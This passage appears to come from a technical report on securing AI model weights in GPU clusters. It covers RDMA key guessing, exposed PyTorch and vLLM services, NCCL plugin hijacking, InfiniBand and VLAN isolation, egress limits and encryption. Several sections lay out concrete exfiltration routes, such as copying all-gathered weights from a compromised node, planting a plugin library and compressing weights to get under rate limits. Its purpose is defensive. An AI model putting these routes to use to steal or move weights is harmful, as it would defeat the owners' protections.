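Mellanox now belongs to NVIDIA. Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight proposed mitigations in the first paper.

Most of the results depend on the predictable numbers. According to Xing and colleagues' summary of the first paper, Broadcom's NICs increased each new rkey by a fixed amount, while other NICs used weak randomness. All five NIC models that Taranov and colleagues tested assigned queue pair numbers in sequence, starting from a fixed value after a reboot. The remaining obstacle is a 24-bit sequence number in each packet. On a ConnectX-6 Dx, Taranov and colleagues' tool tried every possible value in 1.6 seconds.

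*RoCE BALBOA* cites this kind of work as proof that hijacking an RDMA connection is simple. That is fair for a user who shares the victim's NIC, but being able to forge packets doesn't mean the user can steal weights. The forged connections in Taranov and colleagues' tests never received acknowledgements, because the target replied to the real connection. If an attacker forges a read from the victim's machine, the data should likewise go to the victim. Forged packets can still corrupt a model or stop a job. An administrator of another machine who takes over the victim's network address might also receive the replies, and network isolation has to prevent that.

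In the attack that matters more for secrecy, a customer connects legitimately to a shared server, guesses the rkey of another customer's region in the same protection domain, and receives the data as an ordinary reply. A training job doesn't need to accept connections from strangers, so this attack mainly threatens shared storage and services that distribute weights to several customers. Giving each customer a separate protection domain would stop it.

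Malware on a node can expose the node's memory even more easily, by registering it and letting an outside machine read it. Xing and colleagues note that such reads leave no trace in the server's software logs.

Some of the attacks only disrupt connections. Taranov and colleagues cut one connection from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s by forging congestion notices. They also showed that an ordinary user could trick applications into dropping connections elsewhere on the network. Encrypting traffic between the machines with IPsec stopped the forged congestion notices, but not packets from a user on the same NIC as the victim, because the two shared one encrypted channel.

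### A defence in the switch

Bedrock, a system by Xing and colleagues, restores checks on the transfer path by running them in the network switch instead of on the server's CPU. The switch stores which port each machine connects to, so it can drop packets that arrive on the wrong port for their source address. For programs on the same machine, a small monitor in the kernel records which process created each queue pair, and the switch uses that record to confirm the sender. The switch can also hold a list of the memory ranges that each group of connections may read or write.

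It also restores some logging. The switch records requests rather than every data packet, which is enough to show who read which addresses. The switch can also block a machine that tries many different rkeys.

This would help an operator who wants records that a compromised server can't alter, but the design assumes the network is trusted and covers only RoCEv2. It also has to read the RDMA headers, so it would not work on traffic that the servers encrypt before sending. A programmable switch with 3.2 Tb/s of capacity costs $8,695 according to the paper, and a single node with eight 400 Gb/s NICs can fill that capacity. In 2023, Intel stopped investing in new Tofino chips, which the paper uses as its main example.

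### What changed after the attacks

There is little public evidence of fixes. When Taranov and colleagues contacted RDMA vendors, some pointed to Linux's RDMA controller, which stops one local user from taking all of a NIC's connections but doesn't address forged packets. The controller can even make it easier for remote clients to exhaust a server's connections, because it limits how many the server can have.

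The first request to vendors in *Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications* (Taranov, 2022) is to add the sender's queue pair number to each packet. The RoCEv2 packet that Inavolu and Hasan showed in 2026 has the same fields as before, without that number. Resource limits also remain inadequate. On a ConnectX-6 in 2026, Wang and colleagues acted as a hostile neighbour by opening 100 queue pairs, which cut a victim's throughput from 91.5 to 3.3 Gb/s. Their software nearly eliminated the loss, but it runs inside the tenant's own process, and they describe it as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary.

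Vendors could make rkeys and queue pair numbers less predictable with a firmware update alone, but it is unclear how many have. An operator can ask the vendor, or register test memory regions after several reboots and compare the rkeys. Until the operator has a good answer, it is safer to assume that another user of the same NIC can guess these values.

### CloakLM's assumptions and its defence

CloakLM, the system by Jain and colleagues for protecting models during serving, assumes a wider range of attacks than its authors tested:

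| Threat | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Another machine reads a badly separated RDMA region | Assumed, not tested |
| Another tenant's GPU reads memory over NVLink or RDMA | Assumed; the paper cites Rothenberger and colleagues, who tested NICs |
| Someone with a modified driver copies GPU memory over PCIe | Tested, using the method of an earlier attack called TunnelS |
| A device on the PCIe bus records the weights as they load | Emulated in software, following an earlier attack called Hermes |

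The paper is therefore evidence about PCIe and raw GPU memory. It doesn't show that anyone has stolen weights over RDMA.

CloakLM leaves the weights unencrypted but makes them harder to reassemble. It loads the layers in random order, scatters each tensor across physical memory in 2 MB pages, and can move the pages again while the model runs. The GPU's address tables record the real order, so the model works normally. Extra traffic also fills the PCIe link during loading, which raised the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

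To test the scattering, Jain and colleagues copied GPU memory and tried different page orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild 64 MB in the same time with it. In the emulated PCIe attack, shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of a stolen two-class image classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing.

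The 64 MB result mainly shows that trying every page order is infeasible, since 64 MB is 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. But neighbouring parts of a weight matrix often have related statistics, which a thief could use to match pages without trying every order. The paper doesn't test this. Its stated goal is to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. It excludes attackers who control the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware or can read the address tables, and it covers only serving, not training.

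CloakLM may hinder someone who copies raw memory, but it offers little protection against someone who reads the weights over RDMA with a valid rkey. The NIC uses its own copy of the address translations, so a remote machine with that rkey reads a registered tensor in its proper order, however scattered the physical pages are. Moving the pages after registration would also leave the NIC with outdated translations, so the program would have to register the tensor again.

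### One compromised node among eight

Suppose an intruder takes over one node of a job that uses the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. The model's 140 GB are spread over 64 GPUs in eight nodes, so the intruder starts with the 17.5 GB on that node's GPUs. How much more the intruder can get depends on which memory the other nodes have registered and on how the job divides its work.

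In a serving job with one pipeline stage per node, only activations normally cross the network. If the peers expose only NCCL's staging buffers, then with eight channels, each connection gives access to 32 MiB. Sixteen connections would expose 512 MiB of activations rather than weights, and only if they allow remote reads. Both the memory region and the queue pair must permit a remote read, and NCCL's ordinary transfers between nodes only need writes.

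The intruder can read far more if the peers have registered their weights for remote reading. With keys to the two neighbouring nodes, the intruder can read another 35 GB, and with keys to all seven peers, the full 122.5 GB they hold, which takes about 0.3 seconds over eight 400 Gb/s NICs.

| What the other nodes expose for reading | Serving, one pipeline stage per node | Fully sharded training |
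|---|---|---|
| Staging buffers only | 17.5 GB of weights | 140 GB |
| Weights on the two neighbouring nodes | 52.5 GB | 140 GB |
| Weights on every node | 140 GB | 140 GB |

Registration makes no difference in the last column. The all-gathers deliver the other 122.5 GB to the compromised node during a normal training step. The intruder only has to copy each layer before the framework reuses the memory, and 140 GB fits in the main memory of a typical GPU server. Better rkeys, separate protection domains and a strict IOMMU would not prevent this theft, because the node is meant to receive the weights as part of the job.

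Those checks still protect data that the all-gathers don't send. A common setup for the Adam optimizer keeps 12 bytes of extra state per parameter, or 840 GB for this model. A thief would want that state to continue the training run. The checks also protect other jobs on the cluster.

When serving a model, it is safest to register the weights only during a refresh, and to choose carefully whether the refresh uses remote writes or remote reads. In TransferEngine, trainers write new weights into the inference GPUs, so operators can disable remote reads on those GPUs. In TensorHub, workers read weights from one another, so the weights must be remotely readable. An intruder with only write access could corrupt the model but couldn't read the weights.

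Short-lived keys also help, because a key that is valid for the few seconds of a weight refresh gives an intruder far less opportunity than one that lasts for weeks. Taranov and colleagues compared two programs for network storage. One, SPDK, registered its memory once and used a single key for everything, and they could alter its data. The Linux kernel's version registers memory for each request and withdraws the key afterwards, and the same attack worked on it only in very specific conditions. The experiment tested forged writes to storage, but the same reasoning applies to weights.

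In training, the only effective remedy is to send each node fewer weights. Putting whole pipeline stages on separate nodes and sharding only inside each node would limit the intruder to 17.5 GB, though it may slow the job. Sharding a complete copy among each node's own GPUs instead reduces network traffic but puts all 140 GB on every node.

### The single-tenant reply

Many operators would answer that they rent or own the whole cluster, so there is no hostile neighbour to guess keys or forge packets. This relies on what Pinkerton and Deleganes call "Partial Mutual Trust", the assumption that no member of a group of connections will attack the others, while everyone outside the group is untrusted. The ranks of a training job are such a group, so NCCL's use of a single protection domain makes sense under that assumption.

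The reply is a good answer to the threat from one of the four attackers, another tenant. It makes the attacks on shared NICs much less relevant and justifies turning off ACS between a GPU and its NIC. It doesn't address an outsider who gains control of a management server or a switch port on the same network, or someone who can open the server and replace a NIC.

Access checking is weakest against a compromised node, because that node belongs to the operator and is already inside the trusted group. Larger jobs are more likely to include one. If each node had an independent 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, a job on 1,000 nodes would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised node. Nodes usually run identical software, so their risks aren't independent, and one flaw could compromise all of them. In fully sharded training, one compromised node is enough to expose the whole model.

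## Isolating the cluster network and its set-up services

Before ranks exchange weights over RDMA, they find each other over ordinary TCP connections. Most of the services they use for this accept anyone who can reach them, and some will run code that a stranger sends. That code runs inside the process that holds the weights, so an attacker doesn't need to forge a packet or guess an rkey. An operator therefore has to restrict access to these TCP services as well as partition the RDMA network.

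### How ranks find each other

PyTorch calls this step rendezvous. By default, each process reads two environment variables, `MASTER_ADDR` and `MASTER_PORT`, which point to the machine with rank 0. That machine runs a TCPStore, a table of names and values that the other ranks can read and change over the network. A job that uses NCCL then starts roughly as follows:

1. Every rank connects to the TCPStore.
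2. Rank 0 gets a unique ID from NCCL, which includes an address where the other ranks can reach it, and puts the ID in the store.
3. The other ranks read the ID and open NCCL's own TCP connections. This stage is the bootstrap.
4. The ranks exchange queue pair numbers and other details over TCP, then open their RDMA connections.

In principle, someone who can change the store could replace the ID in step 2 with one that points to their own machine. That machine could then try to take a rank's place, and in fully sharded training every rank receives the whole model.

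Very large jobs can depend even more on the TCPStore. Si and colleagues found that beyond about 64,000 ranks, connections to NCCL's central bootstrap server overflowed a queue and failed silently. In Meta's NCCLX, ranks discover their peers through the TCPStore instead, which solves the scaling problem but gives an unauthenticated service more influence over which ranks connect to each other.

### The PyTorch and vLLM security policies

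PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as distributed with version 2.6.0, says the distributed features are for internal communication only. For performance reasons, these features have no authorization and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and execute whatever work they receive, so anyone with access to the network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. PyTorch's developers don't count any of this as a vulnerability.

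The inference engine vLLM builds on these features. vLLM's *Security* repeats PyTorch's warnings and says that all traffic between nodes is insecure by default, including tensor-parallel traffic and KV-cache transfers. It tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. The warning also applies to single servers, because vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features even on one machine, which may leave the TCPStore open to other machines.

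Vulnerability scanners are a poor guide to this behaviour because PyTorch regards it as intended. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes remote code execution through PyTorch's distributed features. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and a note that several parties dispute it. In a PyTorch forum thread, *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user updated PyTorch from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 to clear a similar alert, but the alert remained. The reply pointed to a CVE record that had been withdrawn as invalid. Neither an alert nor a clean scan settles whether a cluster is exposed, because that depends on which machines can reach the ports.

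vLLM has other ways in. Its API key protects only web addresses that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. Two of the unprotected addresses, `/init_weight_transfer_engine` and `/update_weights`, serve the weight refreshes used in reinforcement learning. vLLM warns that an attacker could use the second to alter the model. Stealing weights would be easier through `/collective_rpc`, which can run any method in the engine, but it exists only if someone has turned on development mode. An optional gRPC interface has no authentication at all. A reverse proxy that forwards only an approved list of addresses closes most of these routes to outside users.

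Attackers may not need a machine on the internal network either. vLLM can give a model a Python interpreter that runs in a Docker container. This feature is off by default, but if an operator enables it, the container has no network isolation, and code inside may be able to reach PyTorch's ports. A user who can get the model to write hostile code could attack the cluster from within.

### CVE-2025-47277, a store that listened everywhere

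Because of a flaw in vLLM, an operator could follow the advice and still expose a port. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), the flaw affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only servers that used the PyNcclPipe component with V0, vLLM's older engine. PyNcclPipe moves KV caches between servers, using NCCL to carry the caches from GPU to GPU and ordinary CPU code to exchange control messages.

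The receiving server unpacked those messages with Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions to execute, so anyone able to deliver a crafted message could run code in the vLLM process. The flaw concerned KV caches, but that process also has access to the weights.

vLLM's developers meant these messages to stay on a private network, whose address the operator supplied with the `--kv-ip` option. vLLM passed the address to a TCPStore. The store used it only as the address for clients to contact, and listened on every network interface the server had. A server with one private and one public interface therefore accepted connections on both. PyTorch considers this the correct behaviour.

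Since version 0.8.5, vLLM has made the store listen only on the private interface. Other programs can do the same by opening the listening socket themselves and passing it to the store. PyTorch supports this only with the store's older networking code, which a program selects with `use_libuv=False`. The fix still leaves the port open to every machine on the private network.

The official CVE record gives the flaw a score of 9.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* gives it 7.5 and rates it "Moderate". The two assessments agree that the attacker needs no account and that the damage could be severe, but differ on how hard the attack is:

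| Assumption | CVE record | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker starts | Any network | The same or a neighbouring network |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Score | 9.8 | 7.5 |

Under the standard formula, changing only the attacker's starting point lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.8. The greater difficulty of the attack accounts for the rest of the drop, to 7.5. Red Hat labels the severity "Moderate", although 7.5 normally counts as "High". Its reasons are that the configuration is rare, that vLLM's documentation includes warnings, and that Red Hat's own products put vLLM on an isolated network by default.

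That reasoning suits a shared GPU cluster less well than a company worried mainly about attacks from the internet, because another tenant or a compromised node on the cluster already has the network access that Red Hat treats as an obstacle. Of the three numbers, 8.8 fits such an attacker best.

### Protecting NCCL's and Gloo's connections

NVIDIA's *Setup* makes the user responsible for running NCCL on a secure network, for both the bootstrap and fast transfers. `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME` controls which interfaces the bootstrap uses. NCCL treats its value as a prefix, so `eth1` also matches `eth10`, and `eth` matches every interface whose name starts with `eth`, possibly including a public one. An equals sign before the name, as in `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME==eth1`, requires an exact match.

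NCCL also checks a 64-bit number when connections open. AMD's version of NVIDIA's settings list suggests deriving this number from the job's Slurm ID for some connections, so that unrelated jobs don't connect by accident. Job IDs are easy to guess, so a number derived from one does not work as a password.

A stronger option is to encrypt and authenticate the TCP connections with TLS, the protocol that protects websites. The operator must build NCCL with OpenSSL 3, and the program must give every rank the same secret key, at least 32 bytes long, before NCCL opens any connection. NCCL then rejects connections from ranks that lack the key. If the key is invalid or the build lacks TLS, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted.

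NVIDIA limits this protection to NCCL's own TCP traffic. It covers the bootstrap and the fallback to TCP sockets, but not RDMA, NVLink or plugins with their own transport. The weights therefore still cross the RDMA network in plaintext. At this stage, the protection keeps strangers from joining the bootstrap. The application must also deliver the key and the unique ID safely, because sharing the key through an open TCPStore would expose it to the people it was meant to keep out.

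Since version 2.23, NCCL has had a performance setting, `NCCL_OOB_NET_ENABLE=1`, that runs part of the set-up over the fast network instead of TCP. On an InfiniBand or RoCE cluster, that part no longer has TLS protection.

NCCL's health-monitoring service, RAS, opens its own TCP connections. It is on by default and, according to NVIDIA, runs a thread in each NCCL process that connects to the RAS threads in other processes. Tools that query the service connect to port 28028, which by default accepts connections only from the same machine. An administrator who opens the port to other nodes should restrict access with a firewall.

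Gloo can use TLS too, if the build includes OpenSSL. In PyTorch, `GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT=TCP_TLS` turns it on, and other settings specify the private key, the certificate and the authority that signed it. TLS protects the data Gloo moves between ranks, including any weights sent from main memory, but not the TCPStore, where the ranks first look up each other's addresses.

### Plugins that NCCL loads by name

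A plugin runs inside the job's process, so whoever chooses the plugin can read the weights. NVIDIA gives this search order for network plugins:

1. NCCL tries the library named in `NCCL_NET_PLUGIN`.
2. If that fails, it treats the value as a suffix. For the value `foo`, it looks for `libnccl-net-foo.so`.
3. If the variable is empty, it looks for `libnccl-net.so`.
4. If it finds no plugin, it uses its built-in code.

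Because of the third step, an attacker doesn't have to set anything. Placing a file called `libnccl-net.so` in a directory that the system searches for libraries is enough. NCCL looks in similar ways for plugins that choose algorithms, record performance or supply settings. Recent versions add plugins for GPU-initiated and one-sided transfers.

NCCL's plugins matter more when an attacker can change only a configuration file, because someone who fully controls a job's environment variables can already use Linux's `LD_PRELOAD` to load any library into a program. NCCL reads settings from `/etc/nccl.conf` and from `.nccl.conf` in the user's home directory. Home directories are often on shared storage, so one altered file can affect every node in the next job. RCCL reads up to three more files, including `/var/run/rccl.conf`, which set-up tools generate while the node runs.

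Operators who need no plugin can set the variables for each plugin type to `none`. Some cloud networks, including Amazon's EFA, require a plugin. For these, specifying the full path to a file that only administrators can change is safer than using a short name. NCCL's configuration files should also be writable only by administrators.

### Partitions and management keys on InfiniBand

Closing the TCP ports doesn't isolate the RDMA network, where another job's nodes may share the same switches. InfiniBand separates jobs with partitions, and the subnet manager decides which partitions each port belongs to. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key, and the receiving NIC discards packets whose key isn't in its table. Switches can make the same check if the operator turns it on.

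Fifteen bits of the P_Key identify the partition, and the remaining bit gives the type of membership. For example, 0x8111 marks a full member of a partition and 0x0111 a limited member of the same partition. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members. In NVIDIA's example layout, the subnet manager is the only full member of the default partition, so every node can reach it there, but the nodes can't reach one another unless they share a second partition.

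NCCL normally uses the first entry in a port's partition table, which may not be the one the operator intended. Since version 2.31, a job can specify its partition with `NCCL_IB_PKEY_VALUE`. If the port doesn't belong to that partition, the connection fails with a warning.

*NVIDIA InfiniBand - Security Overview and Guidelines* (NVIDIA, 2025) classes all of InfiniBand's keys as access tokens. They are numbers that travel in the packets, and the receiver only checks that they match; they don't encrypt the data. A P_Key has only 32,768 possible values, so anyone could guess it. A node is kept out of a partition because its own port and the neighbouring switch port have no entry for that partition. Partitions can confine a compromised server while the switches work correctly, but they don't protect against someone who taps a cable or controls a switch, because the data is readable.

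The partition tables are only as safe as the right to change them. A management key, or M_Key, guards each port's settings, and the subnet manager can give every node a different one. How well the key protects the port depends on its protection level:

| Level | What a machine without the key can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Read the port's settings, including the M_Key itself |
| 1 | Read the settings, with the M_Key shown as zero |
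| 2 or 3 | Nothing |

At level 0, any machine that can send management packets can ask for the key and then use it, so the key stops only accidental changes.

The key can also expire. A port that receives a wrong key reports it to the subnet manager. If the manager does not answer within a set period, the port drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over. An attacker who can take the subnet manager offline could exploit this. Setting the period to zero makes the protection permanent, but recovery then depends on a standby manager that has the keys.

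An attacker with root access to a node might instead start a second subnet manager. If a subnet has two managers, the one with the higher priority takes over, and a tie goes to the one with the lower hardware identifier. A random SM_Key shared only by the legitimate managers prevents such a takeover, as does a list of approved identifiers. NVIDIA also offers a firewall in the NIC's firmware that stops the server from sending subnet management packets, which partition keys don't apply to. On rented servers where the customer has root access, the operator also needs the Secure Host setting, which prevents the customer from turning the firewall off.

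A compromised NIC can still report a false identity. Subnet managers recognise devices by a 64-bit identifier that each device reports from its own flash memory. If two devices report the same identifier, the manager isolates them, so an impostor can at least cut off the genuine device. The remedy is a file that lists which device belongs on each switch port. The operator must update the file after every cabling change, and a device that isn't in it gets no configuration.

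### VLANs and access lists on RoCE

Ethernet has no subnet manager, so the operator separates networks with rules on the switches. Virtual LANs (VLANs) divide one physical network into as many as 4,094 numbered ones. The switch assigns each server's port to a VLAN and doesn't pass frames directly from one VLAN to another. As with P_Keys, the switch provides the protection, and the number is not a secret.

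A VLAN alone can fail to isolate the network in two ways. First, some switch ports accept VLAN numbers added by the server, which lets a compromised server choose its own network. Such ports should accept only the numbers the server needs. Second, a router that connects two VLANs will forward RoCEv2 packets between them unless a rule blocks them.

Access lists on the switches supply that rule. RoCEv2 uses UDP port 4791, as Inavolu and Hasan show in their breakdown of a packet. For a job on eight nodes with eight NICs each, all in one block of 64 addresses, a generic list might read:

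```
permit udp 10.1.7.0/26 10.1.7.0/26 eq 4791
deny   udp any any eq 4791
```

The list identifies senders by the source address in each packet, so another tenant can pretend to be in the job by forging that address. To prevent this, the switch must also drop packets whose source address doesn't belong to the port they arrived on. These rules don't apply to RoCE's first version because it has no IP header, but blocking its Ethernet type, 0x8915, stops that traffic.

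Access lists on a shared cluster become outdated when a job ends and its nodes go to another customer. Unless the scheduler and the switches share that change automatically, someone has to remember to remove the old permissions.

### Virtual functions and containers

Switches see ports, but several tenants may share one NIC through its virtual functions. The host can fix the VLAN of each function:

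```
ip link set eth0 vf 3 vlan 107 spoofchk on
```

The last part makes the NIC reject packets with a forged hardware address. The tenant can't change either setting from inside the virtual machine. NICs differ in whether they apply such checks to RDMA packets as well as ordinary ones, so an operator should test this on the installed model. All of these checks depend on the NIC's firmware, which had serious flaws in this separation in 2026.

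Containers are less strongly isolated because they share the host's kernel. Kubernetes, the usual system for managing containers on AI clusters, can restrict which containers communicate, but its network policies normally act on traffic in the kernel. If containers have direct access to RDMA devices, their RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel, so they can exchange data freely over RoCE even under a strict Kubernetes policy.

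A safer design gives each container a virtual function with its own VLAN. Inavolu and Hasan demonstrate the first part, assigning virtual functions to containers. In their system, each node advertises its virtual functions, a container requests one with certain features, and Kubernetes attaches a match. By default, Linux lets every container see all of the host's RDMA devices, although a container also needs permission to open a device's file before it can use that device. The command `rdma system set netns exclusive` confines each device to one container's network. Containers in privileged mode can usually open every device file on the host, so workloads from different customers should never use that mode.

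### Watching traffic that the kernel doesn't see

A host firewall can still protect the TCP services described above. It can also stop an ordinary RDMA connection from starting, because programs often exchange queue pair numbers over TCP. But two machines under an attacker's control can exchange those numbers some other way, and their RDMA traffic then bypasses the firewall. Packet capture on the server normally misses this traffic too, because tools such as tcpdump copy packets from the kernel, and RDMA traffic doesn't pass through it. Some NICs can copy RDMA packets to a capture tool, and switches can mirror a port, but both methods create another copy of the plaintext weights that needs protection.

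Byte counters are safer because they contain none of the transmitted data. On Linux, the file `port_xmit_data` under `/sys/class/infiniband` records how much data each port has sent. It counts in four-byte units, so sending 1 TB through one NIC raises it by 250 billion. A monitoring script that treats the value as bytes will report a quarter of the true volume. On InfiniBand, a performance management key can stop other machines from resetting the counters.

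Counters show the volume of traffic but not its destination. Many Ethernet switches can also sample packet headers, and sparse sampling can still catch a bulk copy. A terabyte takes about 244 million packets of 4,096 bytes each, so a switch that samples one packet in 10,000 would record roughly 24,000 of them, each with its source and destination address. Even a 1 GB fragment would leave about 24 samples. An operator can compare the sampled address pairs with the scheduler's list of jobs and investigate any pair that doesn't share a job.

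InfiniBand devices can automatically send the subnet manager a message, called a trap, when a packet arrives with the wrong P_Key or M_Key. A healthy cluster should produce very few of these traps, so a burst from one port suggests either a misconfigured node or someone probing the network.

The last barrier is a limit on data leaving the cluster. The RDMA network needs no route to the internet, which leaves the frontend network as the only electronic way out. How tightly outbound traffic can be limited there depends on the cluster's job. If a serving cluster produces 100,000 tokens per second, at four bytes of text each, its output is 400 KB per second. At that rate, sending out 1 TB of weights would take 29 days.

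Real services send formatting along with the text. If each token travels in its own 200-byte message, the same cluster sends 20 MB per second, and a limit loose enough to allow this would let 1 TB out in 14 hours. The limit works better between the GPU nodes and the gateway, which can then add the formatting. The operator should also cap the cluster's total output, because a hundred nodes with separate limits could each send a hundredth of the model.

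A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them. Reducing the 70-billion-parameter model from two bytes to four bits per parameter cuts it from 140 GB to 35 GB, which can be sent in about a day even at 400 KB per second. For smaller models, a rate limit mainly delays theft, and it is of little use without an alarm on unusual daily transfer totals.

Training clusters are harder to limit because they legitimately send checkpoints of many terabytes to storage. The operator can allow them full speed to the storage servers and almost no bandwidth to anywhere else, but the storage system then needs its own outbound limit.

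### Checks and signs of failure

An operator should repeat these checks after any change to the network or the software. The isolation test requires TCP port 18515 to be open between the two test nodes, because `ib_write_bw` uses that port to set up its connection before it sends anything by RDMA. If a firewall blocks the port, the test fails even on an RDMA network with no isolation.

| Check | Result that signals failure |
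|---|---|
| From a machine outside the job, run `nc -vz NODE PORT` with the job's `MASTER_PORT` | The connection opens |
| Run `ss -ltnp` on each node during a job | A process listens on all interfaces (`0.0.0.0`, `*` or `[::]`) and no firewall rule covers its port |
| Run `pip show vllm` | Version 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 on a server that uses PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine |
| Start an NCCL test job with TLS and give one rank the wrong key | The job starts normally |
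| Run `grep '\.so' /proc/PID/maps` on a process that holds weights | A library that isn't in the inventory |
| From an ordinary InfiniBand node, run `smpquery portinfo LID` for another node's port | The port replies |
| Run `ib_write_bw` between nodes in different partitions or VLANs | The program reports a bandwidth |
| Run `ls /dev/infiniband` in a container that doesn't need RDMA | The list includes a `uverbs` device |
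| Send 10 GB of random data from a GPU node to an outside server | The data arrives and nobody gets an alert |

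## Encrypting weights between nodes

Partitions, VLANs and access lists control where packets may go, but anyone who taps a cable or controls a switch can still read them. Encryption prevents this, but any component that handles a shard before encryption or after decryption still has access to the plaintext.

| Where encryption happens | What still handles plaintext | Who holds the keys | Attackers it stops |
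|---|---|---|---|
| On each link (MACsec) | Both hosts, both NICs and usually every switch | NICs, switches and whoever configures them | Someone who taps a cable or plugs in an unauthorised machine |
| Inside the RDMA protocol (sRDMA) | Both hosts and both NICs | The application and the NIC | Cable taps, compromised switches and other users of the same NIC |
| In the NIC (IPsec, PSP, Ultra Ethernet) | Both hosts and both NICs | The NIC and often the host's kernel | Cable taps and compromised switches |
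| On the GPU, before the data reaches the library | The GPU and any software or device that can read its memory | The job's own process | Cable taps, compromised switches and anyone who records traffic inside the NIC |

None of these methods stops a compromised node inside the job, which has the keys.

Nearly all of them use the AES-GCM cipher. It generates a stream of pseudorandom bits from a key, a counter and a nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key), and the sender combines this stream with the data. A 16-byte tag lets the receiver detect changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that using a nonce twice could let an attacker infer the secret key. More exactly, reuse exposes the key that protects the tags and reveals how the two plaintexts differ.

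A training job accidentally repeats every nonce if it restarts from a checkpoint with its old key and resets its message counter to zero, so each start needs a new key. Random nonces don't solve this problem at high network speeds. A 400 Gb/s NIC sends about 12 million 4,096-byte packets per second, which would reach the US standard's limit for random nonces, about 4.3 billion messages per key, in six minutes.

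### MACsec on each link

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between neighbouring devices. According to Nokia's documentation, it covers everything from its own header to the end of the payload, including the VLAN number, and leaves only the hardware addresses readable. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026) describes it as hop-by-hop protection. On a path through three switches, a shard crosses four encrypted links, but each switch decrypts it and encrypts it again. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a switch's operating system can therefore still read the weights.

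MACsec can also run between two machines across switches that forward frames by hardware address alone, and those switches then need no keys. However, large RoCEv2 networks normally route packets between racks by IP address, which MACsec would hide from the switches.

Neighbouring devices can agree on keys through a login protocol called 802.1X, or an operator can load the keys in advance or distribute them from a central system. According to *Quantum-Resistant Networks*, the encryption itself is safe against quantum computers if the keys are long enough. The key agreement is the weak point because it may use older public-key methods. This matters to an owner who expects the weights to stay valuable for many years, because a thief could record the traffic now and decrypt it later.

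Inavolu and Hasan moved MACsec to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. The DPU copies the program's data over PCIe into a buffer in its own memory, builds the RoCEv2 packets in software and encrypts them at the network port. The host's program needs no changes, but the buffer holds another plaintext copy, and the DPU's operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base. In their slides, Inavolu and Hasan describe the encryption as line-rate but give no figure.

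### sRDMA, a design from 2020

Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020), in *sRDMA*, proposed adding encryption to the RDMA protocol itself, at a time when IPsec, the standard way to encrypt internet traffic, did not yet support RDMA. They decided against leaving encryption to applications because an RDMA write bypasses the receiving CPU, so software cannot reject a replayed or forged packet before it reaches memory. The CPU would also have to check and decrypt all the data afterwards, which gives up much of the benefit of RDMA.

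In sRDMA, the application installs a key on each queue pair and chooses whether to authenticate only the headers, authenticate the whole packet, or encrypt the payload as well. RDMA's 24-bit sequence numbers are too short to serve as nonces, because a NIC sending 200 million packets per second uses them up in about 80 milliseconds. Both ends therefore keep a 64-bit counter, which would last about 2,900 years at that rate. The sender transmits only the lowest 24 bits, and the receiver works out the rest.

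Taranov and colleagues compared the overheads with those of IPsec, using 128-bit keys. The last column applies their figures to 10,000 connections:

| Design | Keys | Counters | Added to each packet | NIC memory for 10,000 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 16 bytes per connection | 16 bytes per connection | 32 bytes | 320 KB |
| sRDMA | 16 bytes per connection | 10 bytes per connection | 16 bytes | 260 KB |
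| sRDMA, one key per protection domain | 16 bytes in total | 10 bytes per connection | 16 bytes | 100 KB |

Adding 16 bytes to a 4,096-byte packet is an overhead of 0.4%. In the last design, the NIC derives each connection's key from the domain's key, the two NICs' addresses and the queue pair numbers.

The prototype ran on Broadcom network cards with eight Arm cores. Each host's connection ended at its own card. The sending card encrypted each packet, and the receiving card decrypted it and wrote the data into the second host's memory. At 400 Gb/s, each core would have about 650 nanoseconds to process each 4,096-byte packet it handled. The prototype shows that the design works, but its speed is a poor guide to how fast a card with the same functions in hardware would be.

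The design would work on both InfiniBand and RoCE, but NIC makers chose a different approach. By August 2020, Mellanox's ConnectX-6 Dx offered IPsec for RoCE. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) mentions another proposal, to encrypt RDMA packets with hardware-accelerated DTLS, a version of TLS for individual packets.

### IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet in the NIC

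IPsec leaves the IP header readable, so switches can route a packet without decrypting it, and the weights stay encrypted from one NIC to the other. *sRDMA*, a later talk by Taranov (2021), listed three drawbacks of IPsec for this purpose: it does not support native InfiniBand, the operating system controls its policies, and those policies apply to a remote IP address instead of a single connection. The last drawback explains why IPsec failed to stop a user on the victim's own NIC in the NeVerMore attacks.

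PSP, a protocol from Google, reduces the number of keys a NIC must store. The receiving NIC keeps one master key and combines it with an identifying number to derive a separate key for each connection. Software passes the derived key and the number to the sender over a secure channel. Every packet carries the number, so the receiver can derive the key again when the packet arrives. The IETF draft *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for a newer form of IPsec, intended in part for large computing jobs in which many machines communicate with one another.

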